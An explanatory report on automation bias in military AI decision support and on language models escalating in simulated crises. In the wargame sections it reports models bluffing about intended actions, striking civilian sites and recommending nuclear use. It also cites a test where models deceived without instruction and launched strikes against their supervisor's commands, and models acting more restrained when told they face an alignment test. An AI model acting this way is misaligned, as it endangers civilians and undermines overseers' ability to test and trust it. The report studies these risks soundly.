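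The published results do not cover harm to civilians. Battle managers consider the risk to civilians when they choose a weapon, according to DefenseScoop, but the Air Force has released no measure of how well people or software weighed that risk. At Scarlet Dragon, the live rounds hit practice targets. If a staff there mistook a farm lorry for a launcher, it would waste a missile, and the published figures on speed and staffing would not show the mistake.

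### What to do with the time saved

The case for speed is strongest when a target is about to move. If a missile launcher drives off ten minutes after firing, a staff that needs 19 minutes to plan will be too late, however good its plan, while a staff that needs one minute has nine left to check the plan and act on it. Being faster than the enemy also forces the enemy to respond to a situation that has already changed. According to Kraus, General Chris Donahue, who later commanded the XVIII Airborne Corps, believed that adversaries would force the United States to automate.

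Preparing a decision faster can leave more time to make it carefully. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that when staff save time on planning ammunition deliveries, they can either respond sooner or review plans and explore alternatives. With options for the column ready at 2:30 a.m., the division could wait for a second drone at dawn or move the reserve battalion at once.

Critics object that armed forces tend to use the time saved to make more decisions, and the corps' stated ambition supports this objection. Probasco reports that Army leaders want units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour on which targets to choose or dismiss. In a cell of 20 people, that would allow 72 seconds per decision if one person made it, or 36 seconds if two people worked on it together. The journalist Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included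 large language models and 5,000 afterwards, while the ability to cross-check was eroding. She described an artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but ended up repeatedly clicking "accept", with little idea why the machine had flagged each target. CSIS maintains that Maven can speed up targeting without losing rigour, because analysts can validate its labels quickly, but it offers no error rates to support this.

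Suppose software cuts a one-hour tasking to ten minutes, roughly as Sochia described, and one draft in ten contains a serious flaw. Suppose also that the ten minutes include a quick check that catches half the flaws. Ten extra minutes of checking would raise the share caught to 80%, and 50 extra minutes would raise it to 90%.

| Use of one hour | Taskings completed | Chance that a completed tasking is flawed | Flawed taskings per 100 hours |
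|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 6 | 5% | 30 |
| Ten more minutes of checking | 3 | 2% | 6 |
| Fifty more minutes of checking | 1 | 1% | 1 |

The middle row still triples the crew's original output. If the extra taskings would stop missiles aimed at a city, completing six an hour instead may save more lives than are lost to the flaws, but there is little reason to hurry attacks on buildings that will still be there tomorrow.

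The Air Force could test whether a higher workload changes how many flawed plans get past crews using the software. It could raise the workload in half the runs and keep it unchanged in the others. The published DASH results do not include how many flawed plans the operators caught.

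## Experiments and surveys on people who receive machine advice

Experiments can measure how often people accept flawed advice, which the DASH results leave out. Researchers decide beforehand which advice will be wrong, give it to people, and count how often they follow the wrong advice. Most participants so far have been students or members of the public doing tasks that take a few seconds, so the results are better evidence of how people in general treat advice than of how duty officers do.

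### Friendly or enemy aircraft

The largest of these experiments involved about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, showed participants pictures of aircraft and asked whether each aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants judged ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features hidden. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

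Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. They switched most often when the adviser was an extensively tested human, but when the adviser was still in testing, they switched more often for an AI than for a human. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people expect even an unfinished program to make fewer mistakes than an analyst in training.

Their main finding is that people with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice. They scored each participant from 0 to 1 on familiarity with AI, experience of using it and answers to two quiz questions. In their statistical model, people at the bottom of the scale switched 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate score and 16% for those at the top. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate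 how much they understand. People with moderate scores may have used AI enough to be impressed by it but too little to have seen it fail.

The evidence for the rise is stronger than the evidence for the fall. The 16% figure appears to be the model's prediction for a perfect score of 1, which nobody achieved. For the highest scores in the sample, about 0.9, the published coefficients give a rate of about 19%, close to the rate for people who knew nothing about AI. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions fully correctly, so the experiment included few people with expert knowledge.

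Switching also does not necessarily show over-reliance. About half the advice was right, so a switch could correct a mistake as easily as cause one. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an extensively tested adviser.

### Cadets and civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured errors directly. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted only the easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against the features they could see.

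In the experiment, cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as civilians. The researchers had reasons to expect either this or the opposite, since officers who expect to fight at high speed might hand decisions to software, but military training might also teach them to question it.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
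| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Adjusted estimate for rounds with wrong advice only | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The adjusted estimates are about twice as high because they leave out the rounds in which the advice was right. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and about four rounds in nine came with AI advice, so 236 cadets would have had about 524 rounds with advice, right or wrong. That is close to the 516 in the table. If the advice was wrong in half of those 516 rounds, the cadets' 20 errors amount to 7.8% of the rounds with wrong advice. The same calculation gives 18.0% for civilians. The remaining difference comes from the statistical model, which also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0%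 to 21.3% for civilians, do not overlap.

Kahn and colleagues label the last row of the table "algorithm aversion" and conclude that cadets were as prone to it as civilians. The trial counts make this doubtful. If about 258 of the cadets' rounds included correct advice, cadets kept their first answer in 89% of them. In most of those rounds, they had probably already answered correctly, so they had no reason to change their answer. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer. Measuring aversion would require counting only the rounds in which the participant's first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was right.

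The cadets' lower rate of following wrong advice is more convincing, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training helps but say they cannot prove it. Cadets scored much higher than civilians on knowledge and experience of AI, but these scores did not predict errors once the statistical model adjusted for the other differences. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right compared with 52% for civilians. People who can identify an aircraft themselves need advice less. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

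The groups also differed in other ways. The civilians came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before chatbots became part of daily life for many people. The cadets were at an American academy and answered in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of technology and that most people's understanding of AI has changed little, but a comparison with civilians surveyed in 2025 would have tested this. Fewer than half of the 529 invited cadets completed the survey. They received very little course credit for it, and their mistakes had no consequences.

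Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, and hardly distinguished between human and AI advisers. Among comparable civilians, the description of testing made almost no difference. Cadets were more likely than civilians to find AI exciting, but on balance they disagreed that it is more accurate than people, while civilians agreed. An army would want this combination of enthusiasm and caution, provided that its descriptions of the software are true. In the experiment, advisers described as extensively tested were wrong as often as those described as still in testing.

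### Following a robot that guesses

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much greater deference in a simulated drone mission. They tested 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, half marked as enemies and half as civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to say from memory whether it was an enemy or a civilian. A robot gave its answer, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The robot's answers were random, so they differed from the participant's about half the time, whether or not the participant was right.

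When the robot disagreed, participants in the laboratory reversed their answer 58% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. Online, participants did so 67% of the time, and accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. The loss of accuracy across all rounds would be about half as large, because people almost never changed an answer when the robot agreed. Its agreement still raised their confidence by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, although that agreement carried no information.

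Not all of this deference counts as automation bias, because participants had very little evidence that the robot was unreliable. It told them that it could make mistakes, but they never learned whether it had been right. Their best clue was how often it disagreed with them. Someone who is right 72% of the time would disagree with a robot that answered at random in about six rounds out of 12, and with a robot that is right 90% of the time in about four. Few people would notice that difference. Online participants nevertheless assumed the robot was competent, rating its ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Military staff could make the same assumption about new software, especially if weeks pass before anyone learns whether a label was correct.

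Participants were easier to persuade when they doubted their first answer. In the laboratory, those who reversed an answer had rated their initial confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. The robot's appearance mattered much less. Online, participants reversed 68% of their answers when a humanlike robot disagreed and 65% when a plain machine disagreed through a text box, so ordinary software would probably have a similar effect.

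Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures, and they call for tests on soldiers and police. The cadets in the aircraft experiment followed wrong advice far less often than Holbrook's participants, who had only a fading memory to go on, but the cadets could check the advice against the screen. This suggests that access to evidence matters a great deal, though the two experiments differ in too many ways to measure how much.

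### What officers say they would trust

Surveys can reach more senior people than most experiments do. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare officers for senior posts. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology in a large war and rated their trust in it. The survey software varied nine features at random, so Lushenko could estimate how much each one affected trust. The table gives the main effects on a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust).

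| Change in the description | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| Most civilian deaths instead of fewest | −0.31 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with a person | −0.09 |
| High instead of medium contribution to the mission | +0.05 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Maximum instead of moderate precision | +0.11 |

Officers also trusted manually operated systems less than those with shared control, so they did not simply prefer more human control. It made no clear difference whether China or Russia had adopted the technology, or whether it worked on the ground, in the air or in space.

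Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect, but an officer who receives a recommendation does not yet know how many people will die if the commander accepts it. The survey therefore shows which outcomes would make officers trust a technology, but is less informative about how they would treat a particular recommendation. Several features, such as strikes and full autonomy, also fit drones better than planning software, although Lushenko interprets the results as evidence about high-level decisions. Lushenko notes that the survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

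What people say about trust may also differ from what they do. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical advice in military decisions, participants often denied that a robot had any moral authority. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of those advised by the robot mentioned following it blindly. These comments show that people think about the source of advice, but someone who relies too much on a machine may not realise it. Counting how often people accept wrong advice is a better test of over-reliance.

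### Whether a person catches the errors

Armed forces often reassure critics that a person will review the software's recommendations. That review works only if the person rejects wrong advice without also rejecting too much correct advice.

Decision aids can improve people's performance, but they can also make it worse. In *Impacts of decision support systems on cognition and performance* (2024), Mary Frame's research team asked people to choose truck routes in exercises modelled on intelligence gathering. In one experiment, people who used the aid tended to adopt simpler decision rules, which led them to better routes. In another, the aid improved their choices directly and made the work feel easier. *Supporting dynamic change detection* tested a tool for noticing changes on a simulated warship's display. The tool did not significantly improve how well people classified aircraft, and hostile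 aircraft hit their ship more often, possibly because the tool gave people one more thing to watch.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, measured both kinds of mistake. They asked 131 Australian students to choose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 200 missions, weighing travel time, fuel use and the risk of detection. Software recommended a vehicle and was right 75% of the time. When it also displayed its reasoning, students accepted 91% of its right recommendations and rejected 73% of its wrong ones. Their final accuracy was therefore

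0.75 × 0.91 + 0.25 × 0.73 = 86.5%,

well above the software's 75%. In this setting, a person in the loop did catch most errors.

If the students kept accepting 91% of right advice and rejecting 73% of wrong advice regardless of the software's accuracy, their decisions would be less accurate than the advice itself once the software was sufficiently accurate.

| Software alone | Software with a person reviewing it |
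|---|---|
| 60% | 84% |
| 75% | 87% |
| 89% | 89% |
| 95% | 90% |

Above 89% accuracy, the reviewer introduces more errors than they correct. In practice, an army's reviewers would probably accept more advice as the software improved. They would then overturn fewer right recommendations but miss a larger share of the remaining errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation's accuracy was consistently high than when it varied.

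Tatasciore and colleagues also gave their students good conditions for checking the software's advice. The students had all the information they needed on the screen and up to 25 seconds to use it, and they learned after each mission whether they and the software had been right. An officer who has only a label and a score can't check the advice in the same way.

Reviewers also miss errors that they share with the software. In the West Point experiment, a cadet who had misidentified an aircraft and then received the same wrong answer from the AI had no reason to change it. The 8.3% rate leaves out such cases because it counts only people who switched, so it can be much lower than the share of final answers that were wrong. If cadets began with a wrong answer 23% of the time, as they did in the practice rounds, then about 31% of their final answers after wrong advice would have been wrong.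 This estimate is rough because the later rounds were not identical to the practice rounds.

Missed alerts are even harder to study. Kahn and colleagues could not test whether people notice a threat when the software gives no alert, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answer. Holbrook's experiment could not test this either, because the robot always gave an opinion.

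### Which remedies help

Explanations have the most supporting evidence of the remedies researchers have tried, but they mainly help people accept correct advice. In the vehicle experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues compared a basic display with one that showed how the software had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account. The fuller display raised acceptance of correct recommendations from 86% to 91%, while rejection of wrong ones rose only from 72% to 73%. Students using the fuller display also decided about a second faster and found the work easier.

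Overall accuracy rose from about 82.5% to 86.5% when the software explained its recommendations. The students had scored about 83% in practice missions without any advice, so the recommendations seem to have added little without explanations. This comparison is only approximate because the practice came first and was short.

The explanations contained the clues needed to catch the errors. For example, if the software had failed to account for the rain, its chart had no rain symbol. Students may not have looked closely enough to notice these clues. An earlier experiment, *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, supports this. As Tatasciore and colleagues summarise it, fuller explanations helped people reject wrong advice when they knew the software was less reliable, but not when they knew it was highly reliable. People seem to read an explanation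 more critically when they have a reason to doubt it.

In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, participants looked for a hostile ship with automated help, and adding explanations to that help did not make them more accurate. The researchers suggest that remembering the ships' earlier movements may have left people too little attention for the explanations. Tatasciore and colleagues also cite an experiment in which fuller explanations made people worse at telling right advice from wrong.

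Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to show people how confident the software is. Tatasciore and colleagues gave half their students a label with each recommendation, either "highly confident", which meant the software was right 90% of the time, or "somewhat confident", which meant 60%. Students sensibly trusted the lower label less, rejecting 74% of the wrong recommendations that carried it and 64% of those with the higher label. But they also rejected more correct recommendations with the lower label, and overall they did no better than students who saw no labels.

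Tatasciore and colleagues describe an older experiment in which showing the system's current confidence did help. Pilots had to deal with ice forming on their aircraft, and those who saw this confidence were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only the system's overall reliability. But a common strategy was to reject all low-confidence advice, including advice that was right. If "low confidence" means a 60% chance of being right, this is a mistake unless the pilot has better evidence.

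The labels in the student experiment were also accurate. Labels from overconfident software, such as the US Air Force's experimental targeting program, would encourage users to skip checks they needed to make. An army should test whether the scores match real accuracy before showing them to users.

Another remedy is to require people to record their own judgement before they see the advice. Participants in both aircraft experiments and in the drone simulation did this, yet Holbrook's participants still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. Recording a judgement first may still reduce deference, but these experiments can't show whether it does, because no group saw the advice first. Holbrook and colleagues cite a separate experiment in which making people think more analytically reduced over-reliance on AI, though the task was planning healthy meals. They suggest requiring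 a period of deliberation before the advice appears, or showing it only on request.

Recording a first judgement takes extra time, but it is useful even if it does not change the decision. A headquarters that keeps both the first and final answers can later count how often the software's advice led an officer to abandon a correct answer.

There is only indirect evidence that training helps. The West Point results are consistent with a benefit, but Kahn and colleagues did not assign anyone to training, so they cannot separate its effect from the effect of the traits that lead people to become cadets. A better experiment would give half of a group of soldiers a course on the software's typical mistakes, then test everyone on the same mixture of right and wrong advice. It would need to test them more than once because, if Horowitz and Kahn are right about beginners, a single lesson could make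 soldiers more trusting before further lessons make them more careful.

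## Language models tested in simulated crises

In the experiments on human judgement, researchers decided beforehand what the machine would advise. Other researchers study what language models recommend when free to choose. They put a model in charge of an imaginary country, or make it the country's adviser, and record whether it calms a crisis or makes it worse. Some of the results made headlines, but they depended a good deal on the rules of each simulation.

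### How the tests work

A typical test gives the model a role, a description of the crisis and a list of actions. For the column near the border, the prompt might tell the model that it leads the defending country, describe the twenty vehicles, and offer actions ranging from a telephone call to an air strike. In longer tests, software then reports what every country did and prompts the model for its next move. Some researchers let models write their own responses. These can include ideas that a list leaves out, but they are harder to compare.

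Researchers often convert each model's actions into an escalation score, where escalation means making a conflict more intense or wider. The ranking of models can depend on how many points each action is given. If a blockade scores 10 points and a nuclear strike 60, a model that orders six blockades gets the same score as one that orders a single nuclear strike. If the strike scored 100 points, the model that ordered it would score higher. It helps if researchers also publish how often each model took each action.

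Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) set the pattern for later work with *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, which simulated eight nations, all run by the same language model, and repeated the test with five models. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), the nations chose from 27 preset actions over 14 simulated days, and the one model without training on human feedback escalated most. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that all five models escalated early on. Peaceful actions were still more common, but most of the models occasionally took violent or nuclear action.

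Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) summarise two other early studies in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a US-China wargame with no nuclear options. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with the scenario. In the same year, Shrivastava and colleagues found that rewording a crisis prompt, or just rerunning it, changed the models' decisions. Developers have since replaced the models in all three studies several times, so the studies are now useful mainly for their methods.

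### Nuclear crises between three models

The best-known recent test is *AI Arms and Influence* by Payne (2026) of King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, totalling 329 turns, against each other and against copies of themselves. Each model led one of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Every turn, both sides assessed the opponent, forecast its next move, announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other side's choice.

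The list had 30 actions. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their starting positions. Eleven were diplomatic, economic or conventional military steps, and ten were nuclear. Each had a name and a short description. For example, "Nuclear Signaling" meant announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, and "Limited Nuclear Use" meant a tactical strike on a military target. Payne ranked the actions on a scale from −95 to 1,000 but hid the numbers from the models.

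Payne reports that at least one side escalated to limited nuclear use or beyond in 95% of games. Claude did so in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Three games ended in strategic nuclear war, which meant attacking the enemy's capital and population centres. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

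Payne measured deception by comparing the models' announcements with their actions. Claude's and GPT-5.2's actions roughly matched their announcements about three-quarters of the time, and Gemini's half the time. Claude was mostly accurate about small steps, but in the middle and upper parts of the list, its action was usually more aggressive than its announcement. Payne calls the deception spontaneous, though the game invited it by requiring a public signal and a private action that did not have to match. Governments also bluff their enemies, so these results don't show that a model would deceive the commander it works for. A 2025 test of 12 models is more relevant to that risk. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* reports that models in simulated settings deceived without instruction and even launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands.

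Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behaviour most. In games without a deadline, it lost every match against the other models and typically escalated no further than moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. In games that ended at a fixed turn, it won six out of eight and typically escalated at least to threatening the enemy's cities. A staff that had tested the model only in crises without deadlines would not have expected this behaviour.

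### How the rules pushed the models upwards

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a large enough lead won the game. The models were shown the territorial balance but not the formula. Payne concludes that the side more willing to escalate gains leverage, but the rules partly guaranteed this. The rules also gave threats against cities less weight until one side had used a nuclear weapon, so the first use made later threats more valuable.

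Two of the scenarios with deadlines also encouraged escalation through their wording. One stated that "Success requires decisive nuclear action", and the other warned of national annihilation and said that "all options must be considered". GPT-5.2 was therefore reading more alarming stories in the timed games as well as facing a time limit, and Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the two effects. GPT-5.2 also crossed the nuclear threshold in a timed race for mineral rights whose description did not mention nuclear weapons, which gives some support to the deadline explanation. Playing the same scenario with and without a deadline would be a better test.

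The 95% figure may overstate nuclear use, because it counts every step from limited nuclear use upwards, and two of those steps are threats. Payne notes three cases in which a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If all three came from different games that went no further, nuclear weapons were used in 17 of the 21 games, or 81%, which is still very high. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), confusingly gives 95% for both threats, in its headline, and tactical use, in its text.

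Payne also built in random accidents, which gave each nuclear-level action a 5% to 15% chance of turning into one that was one to three steps higher. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical forum post, points out that these accidents could only escalate the conflict, and that they caused two of the three strategic nuclear wars. Payne also reports that GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower step in both cases. In one of them, it had announced several tactical strikes and then chosen them, so the gap between its announcement and the outcome was not deception. The accidents do not entirely excuse the model, since multiple nuclear strikes were already an extreme choice.

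Nuclear use looks more routine when counted by game than by choice. An average game lasted about 16 turns, which gave the two sides about 31 choices in total. If each choice had an independent 10% chance of being limited nuclear use or higher, about 96% of games (1 − 0.9³¹) would include at least one such choice. The share of games matters because a single nuclear strike in a long war would be a catastrophe, but a staff that asks a model one question needs the share of choices, which shows how often one answer will be extreme.

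### Attacks on civilians

Drinkall adapted the design by Rivera and colleagues to test whether models would attack civilians. In each simulation, six unnamed nations, all run by the same model, fought an air conflict over 14 turns. Each nation chose three actions a turn from a list of 30. Fifteen of these were strikes: five on military targets, five on sites with both military and civilian uses (such as ports and railway stations), and five on plainly labeled civilian sites, such as "Refugee Camp" and "Civilian Hospital". Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models.

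| Model | Runs with any strike on a civilian site | Average number of such strikes per run |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 |

With six nations, a run contained up to 252 actions, and a program choosing at random would have struck civilian sites about 42 times. The models therefore mostly avoided these targets. However, even an occasional recommendation to bomb a hospital is dangerous if staff have stopped reading carefully. Drinkall warns that the models may have been more aggressive because strikes made up half the list of available actions.

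As the conflict went on, the models also chose targets where more people would be expected to die. Drinkall gave each type of civilian or dual-use target a fixed number of expected deaths, based on past wars. The average per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, an increase that could not have been seen in a test with only one decision.

To look for regional bias, Drinkall set the same crisis in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. The setting made no clear difference to strikes on civilian sites. Gemini-2.5 attacked dual-use targets 82% more often in the Middle East than in the South China Sea, but most regional differences were small enough to be due to chance. With only ten runs per model in each region, the study could easily have missed a moderate bias.

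### Asking the same question five times

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and Scale AI, tested eight models on 151 short scenarios written by experts in international relations. About half concerned a crisis or war. In these, the model had to recommend one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The researchers put real countries into the scenarios, shuffled the options, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

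In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended a threat rather than a strike. Each model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers.

All five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts. This is a strict standard, since a model that gave its most common answer 85% of the time would give it five times in a row only 44% of the time (0.85⁵). But for 24% of prompts, the model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would see one confident recommendation and no sign that the next might be different.

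A model can be consistent without being safe. Gemini gave five matching answers on 72% of prompts, more than any other model, and was also the most likely to recommend nuclear use.

### One sentence more or less

Two other studies from 2026 measured how much small changes to a prompt affect a model's answers. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as the strategic adviser to one of two fictional countries in a board game. Only the adviser's country had nuclear weapons. In the final round, the model chose a level of pressure from 0 (pass) to 10 (a nuclear launch and instant victory). The prompt said that the leadership expected to win, and it did not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent ran each model 30 times for every combination of four languages and three situations, in which the country was losing, level or already winning.

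Five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language. The other four did not, and for some of them the launch rate depended on the language. When the sides were evenly matched, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. To test whether the translation caused this difference, Touchent kept the prompt in English and changed only the language in which the model had to reason.

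In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 newer models to act as a leader deciding whether to start a full-scale war. The prompt described the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost each as high or low. Each model then rated its willingness to start the war from 0 to 100. In half of the 12,800 trials, Chupilkin added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" to the start of the prompt.

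| Change to the prompt | What the researchers measured | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tell Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write out its analysis in English (Touchent) | Nuclear launches when already winning | 40% to 93% |
| Tell it to reason in Japanese instead of English (Touchent) | The same | 93% to 37% |
| Say that the model is taking an alignment test (Chupilkin) | Average willingness to start a war | 20.7 to 7.3 |
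| Say that the state's survival is at stake and mention a strategic nuclear strike (Jensen and colleagues) | DeepSeek's recommendations of a nuclear threat or strike | Up 8.3 percentage points |

The first row suggests that longer reasoning does not necessarily make a model more careful. Touchent suggests that the instruction strengthened the model's habit of treating the launch as a strategic problem. In the original English runs, the model launched in one of the 13 cases where its reasoning included words about moral or human consequences, and in 11 of the other 17. The words may not have caused the restraint, because the model produced its reasoning and decision together.

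Chupilkin's added sentence lowered the average rating of all 20 models and changed which facts influenced them. The probability of success had the largest effect on 17 models without the sentence, while civilian victims had the largest effect on 12 with it. The change came mainly from success and domestic support losing influence. The models did not clearly give more weight to civilian victims overall.

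The sentences about survival and a nuclear strike clearly increased nuclear recommendations in three of the eight models Jensen and colleagues tested, but made no clear difference in the other five. A military staff can't tell in advance whether its own model would be affected.

### From a game to a war

Games may make models look more aggressive than they would be in a real crisis, because a model may treat a launch in a board game as just a move in the game. There is some evidence for this objection. Touchent chose the game format because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly about using nuclear weapons.

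Chupilkin's result suggests the opposite. If models become more peaceful when a prompt states that they are being tested, they may also do so when they infer it, and tests would then make them look more restrained than they are. Nobody knows which effect is larger. Either would be a practical problem for planning software, because staffs use it for exercises, hypothetical plans and real operations, and they need advice that does not depend on which of these the model infers from the prompt.

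A second objection is that the prompt and the list of options produce the result. Three of the studies tested GPT-5.2, so comparing its results across them is an unusually good check.

| Test | GPT-5.2's task | How often it went nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| Touchent | Advise on the last move of a game in which a launch wins at once | 93% to 100% of runs, depending on language and situation |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five courses in a written crisis | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
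| Payne, no deadline | Lead a country for up to 40 turns | Limited use or a higher step in 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a country for 12 to 20 turns | Limited use or a higher step in every game |

The model almost never recommended a nuclear strike in one test and almost always did in another. A reported rate such as 95% therefore cannot be used to predict what a model would recommend in a real crisis, where no rule makes the highest step win.

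Comparisons between models in the same test are more reliable. Payne argues that the prompts cannot fully explain the models' behavior, because the three models received the same prompts, played both sides, and still behaved differently. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played a scenario about an alliance under pressure, they went 40 turns without passing the lowest nuclear step. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini threatened cities within 16 turns. Some of the differences may still come from how each model reacts to a detail of the prompt. For example, Payne's instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable, and Gemini repeatedly described its reputation for unpredictability as a tool.

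Lists of options also leave out much of what a good adviser might say. Jensen and colleagues say the missing choices include private signals, talks with allies and requests for more information. When they added "None of the above" to a sample of the crisis questions, models chose it 19% of the time. Across all topics, most of the alternatives models proposed resembled a listed option, often with a condition attached, so the lists had not completely distorted the answers.

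People also escalate in wargames, so a high escalation rate for models means little without a human comparison. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) cites a 2021 study which found that wargames with heavy computer automation were more likely to lead to nuclear use. Of the studies described here, only that of Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human experts, and later papers summarise it differently. Payne describes the models as "significantly more aggressive" than the people, while Touchent quotes the original as saying that responses "can be more aggressive". Jensen and colleagues did not collect expert answers, partly because experts disagree so much that the study would have needed a large and varied group.

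In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), Panda and Reddie, two specialists in nuclear policy and wargaming, suggest that models escalate because of the texts they are trained on. They note that the classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and that governments overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Officials are more doubtful in private, but those discussions rarely reach the training data. This explanation is plausible, though nobody has tested it by training a model on a different mixture of texts.

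Panda and Reddie also object that games between models provide data about models, not about how people behave in a crisis. This is a strong argument against replacing human players in wargames, but a much weaker one against using such games to test decision support, because the buyer needs to know how the model behaves.

### From the model's advice to the staff's decision

Humans can overrule a model that advises them, whereas a model playing a side in a simulated crisis makes the decisions itself. Payne told Axios that nobody is giving a chatbot control of nuclear missiles, but that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). Experiments could measure how much this changes decisions by having staffs handle the same crisis with and without a model's recommendation. Jensen and colleagues list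 such studies among the work still to do.

A rough calculation shows why the answer matters. Suppose a staff working alone would escalate in 10% of crises, and a model recommends escalation in 30%, independently of the staff's view. They disagree in 34% of crises: in 27% only the model favours escalation, and in 7% only the staff does. If the staff gives way in a share s of these disagreements, it escalates in

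10% + s × (27% − 7%) = 10% + 20% × s

of crises. If s is 10%, the total rises to 12%. If s is 58%, the rate at which people in the laboratory version of Holbrook's drone experiment reversed their answers, it rises to about 22%. Officers with hours to argue would probably give way less often than people relying on a fading memory. On the other hand, the model could also influence them before they form a view, by writing the summary or choosing the options.

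The choice of model affects the advice, but no single test can show that a model is cautious in general. In the work by Jensen and colleagues, Claude never recommended nuclear use, yet it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. A military product also adds its own instructions, documents and tools, any of which could change the answers. An armed force therefore has to test the complete system on the kinds of question its staff will ask.

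The models' recommendations also varied with the country named in the prompt. On average across the eight models, 31% of crisis answers recommended a nuclear threat or strike when the model advised North Korea, compared with 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States, although the scenarios were otherwise identical. The differences could reflect prejudice learned from news reports or knowledge of real policy. In a follow-up check, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues do not call the differences bias, because their study design cannot separate prejudice from knowledge of policy.

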